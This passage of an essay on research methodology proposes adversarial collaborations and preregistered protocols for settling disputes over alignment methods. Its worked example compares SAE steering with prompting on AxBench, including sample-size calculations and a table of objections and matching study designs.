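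A dispute about an alignment method should be easier to settle than the one behind the Cogitate experiment. That experiment tested proposals about where and when consciousness arises in the brain, and either side can revise those while keeping the core of its theory. If the phishing team claims that its probe catches 90% of certain messages, running the probe on those messages tests the claim directly.

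### What machine learning has tried

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites workshops at the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS conferences that offered preregistration as an alternative way to publish machine learning research. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote preregistration questions for several kinds of language-processing study and argued for registered reports.

*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) compares searching through hyperparameters for a desired result to repeatedly reanalyzing data in psychology. Because researchers often can't know good settings in advance, it suggests registering the tuning procedure instead of the settings. It also notes that people dispute whether preregistration suits the development of new methods. That concern is fair, because developers need to try things and change their minds, but it applies much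 less to someone testing a finished method.

In alignment research, none of the disputes over unlearning, jailbreak defenses, probing and steering in the earlier sections appears to have started from a protocol that both sides had signed. Some studies did take part of this step. Qi and colleagues let TAR's developers choose the checkpoint, unlearning contests fixed their scoring rules in advance, and one evaluation of defenses against prompt injection named its targets before testing them. Other teams may have agreed on criteria privately, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

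### A model protocol: SAE steering against prompting

The dispute over AxBench would suit an adversarial collaboration because the experiments take few resources to run and both sides have already published code. The following protocol is a proposal, and the two sides could change any of the numbers before signing.

| Item | What both sides sign |
|---|---|
| Claim | Averaged over the concept list, SAE steering scores at most 0.15 points below prompting on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2 |
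| Models | The chat version of Gemma-2-9B with its public SAEs. A second model gets a separate verdict |
| Concept list | 300 tags drawn at random from question-and-answer sites that neither side has used for steering. Nobody may drop a concept |
| Feature-selection rule | A program that receives a tag and 50 example posts and returns up to five features |
| Tuning budget | 100 judged answers per concept for each side: five features at four strengths, or 20 prompts, each on five practice requests |
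| Positive control | Each side supplies 20 other concepts that it has steered successfully. The organizer must get within 0.15 of its average score |
| Judge | An open-weight language model with fixed weights that doesn't know which method produced an answer. People also rate 200 answers from each method |
| Score | The harmonic mean of the three ratings for each answer, averaged over ten new requests per concept |
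| Smallest difference that matters | 0.15 points |
| Deviations | The organizer logs every change. If anyone has seen results, the original plan decides the verdict and the changed analysis appears beside it |

The order of the steps prevents either side from choosing favorable concepts:

1. Both sides sign the protocol and hand in their programs.
2. A neutral organizer publishes a digital fingerprint of each program, so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
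3. The organizer draws the concepts and requests.
4. The organizer runs the positive control and fixes any faults.
5. The programs tune themselves within the budget, and the organizer runs the final test once.

As in a contest, the baseline needs a supporter, so someone who wants prompting to win should write the prompting program.

The margin of 0.15 is a judgment about what users would notice. If one answer in ten drops from 1.5 points to 0, the average falls by 0.15. A company that needs very reliable steering might insist on a smaller margin.

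The human ratings check whether the judge is biased toward one method. Suppose the difference between the judge's rating and a person's rating of the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 200 answers per method, the estimate of this bias has a standard error of $0.5\sqrt{2/200}=0.05$. If the judge appears biased toward one method by more than 0.1, people should rate one answer per concept from each method, and the verdict should be based on their ratings.

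#### How many concepts?

For each concept, subtract the SAE score from the prompting score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these differences and $\delta$ the smallest difference that matters. The test should support the claim if the two methods are truly equal and reject it if prompting is truly better by $2\delta$. To reach the right conclusion 90% of the time in either case, using a 95% confidence interval, it needs about

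$$n=\frac{(1.96+1.28)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

concepts. With $\sigma=0.6$ and $\delta=0.15$, that is 169. The answer depends heavily on both assumptions:

| Standard deviation of the differences | Margin 0.10 | Margin 0.15 | Margin 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 169 | 75 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 379 | 169 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 673 | 299 | 169 |

The proposed 300 concepts are enough at a margin of 0.15 even if the standard deviation is 0.8. A pilot with 40 other concepts would estimate the standard deviation to within about 11%, so the sides could settle the number of concepts before signing. Adding requests per concept is a poor substitute for adding concepts, because a feature that can't steer toward baseball, for example, will fail on every request.

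Including tuning, each method produces 110 answers per concept, or 66,000 answers in total for one model.

The published scores put prompting about 0.5 points ahead of the best filtered SAE result. If that is the true gap and the standard deviation is 0.6, about 31 concepts would be enough to reject the claim. SAE proponents who expect this result could concede before anyone runs the experiment, which would also settle the claim. They might then propose a different claim that they think a test would support, for example that SAE steering resists jailbreaks better than prompting does.

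#### What each outcome will mean

The sides also agree how to read the 95% interval for the average difference, prompting minus SAE:

| Outcome | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below 0 | SAE steering beats prompting on this model |
| The whole interval is below 0.15, but not all of it is below 0 | The claim holds: SAE steering is close enough to prompting |
| The interval contains 0.15 | Undecided, and neither side may cite it as a win |
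| The whole interval is above 0.15 | The claim fails for this model and this selection rule |
| The positive control still fails after repairs, or fewer than 250 concepts have scores | No verdict |

If the claim fails, SAE proponents can propose a better selection rule, but that is a new claim and has to be tested on a new list of concepts. The minimum of 250 concepts deals with the kind of shortfall that the Cogitate agreement did not address.

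Each side should also state how likely it thinks each outcome is, so that a reader can work out how far to move. Suppose SAE proponents give the claim a 70% chance of holding, a 10% chance of an undecided result and a 20% chance of failing, while supporters of prompting say 5%, 10% and 85%. A reader who starts out trusting both sides equally should, if the claim fails, trust the SAE side's view with probability

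$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.85}\approx 0.19.$$

If the claim holds, the probability rises to $0.70/0.75\approx0.93$. An undecided result leaves it at 0.5, because both sides gave that outcome the same probability. If the two sides give nearly the same probability to every outcome, the experiment can't settle their disagreement and they should look for a different experiment.

### When a cheap rerun is enough

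Most objections don't justify this much work. A rerun is enough if the proponents name a specific change, both sides can run the code and the result is unlikely to be close. Carlini did this when he reran Sabre's evaluation with a one-line correction. Rescoring AxBench-style answers or trying higher learning rates for KL Min would also be reruns of this kind.

Even then, the two sides should exchange short messages first. The phishing evaluator could write, "I'll remove the filler tokens and rerun all 30 combinations. If the probe catches 90%, I'll withdraw my conclusion. If it catches less than 80%, will you withdraw your claim?" If the team won't say what result would change its mind, another rerun probably won't end the dispute, and the evaluator learns this before spending time on it.

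More elaborate designs are worthwhile when the sides disagree about what to measure, or when each rerun leads to a new objection. The costs below are rough estimates for methods that run on a few GPUs.

| Objection | Design to choose | Cost | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty execution, with a named mistake | Rerun with that mistake corrected | Hours | Mistakes nobody has noticed |
| Faulty execution, with no named mistake | Positive control on the proponents' own model and data | Hours to days | The control may differ from the disputed case |
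| Poor settings, with better ones named | Rerun with those settings, scored on held-out data | Hours to days | Whether users could have found them |
| Poor settings, with none named | Preregistered search within a fixed budget | Days | Settings outside the range searched |
| Wrong version or missing ingredient | Rerun with and without the part | Hours, or days with retraining | Whether the part belonged to the published method |
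| Use outside the stated scope | Preregistered test inside and outside the limit, after the proponents approve the limit | Days to weeks | Cases near the limit |
| Wrong measure | Rescore the stored outputs both ways | Minutes to days | Which measure matters to users |
| Wrong task | Adversarial collaboration | Months | Whether the agreed task is central to the claim |
| Baseline given more effort | Preregistered equal budgets, with a supporter tuning each method | Days to weeks | What counts as equal effort |
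| Many objections to a costly study | Registered report, with proponents among the reviewers | Months | Objections the reviewers didn't foresee |
| A new objection after every rerun | Adversarial collaboration with a neutral team | Months, or years for a large study | People who never signed may reject the test |
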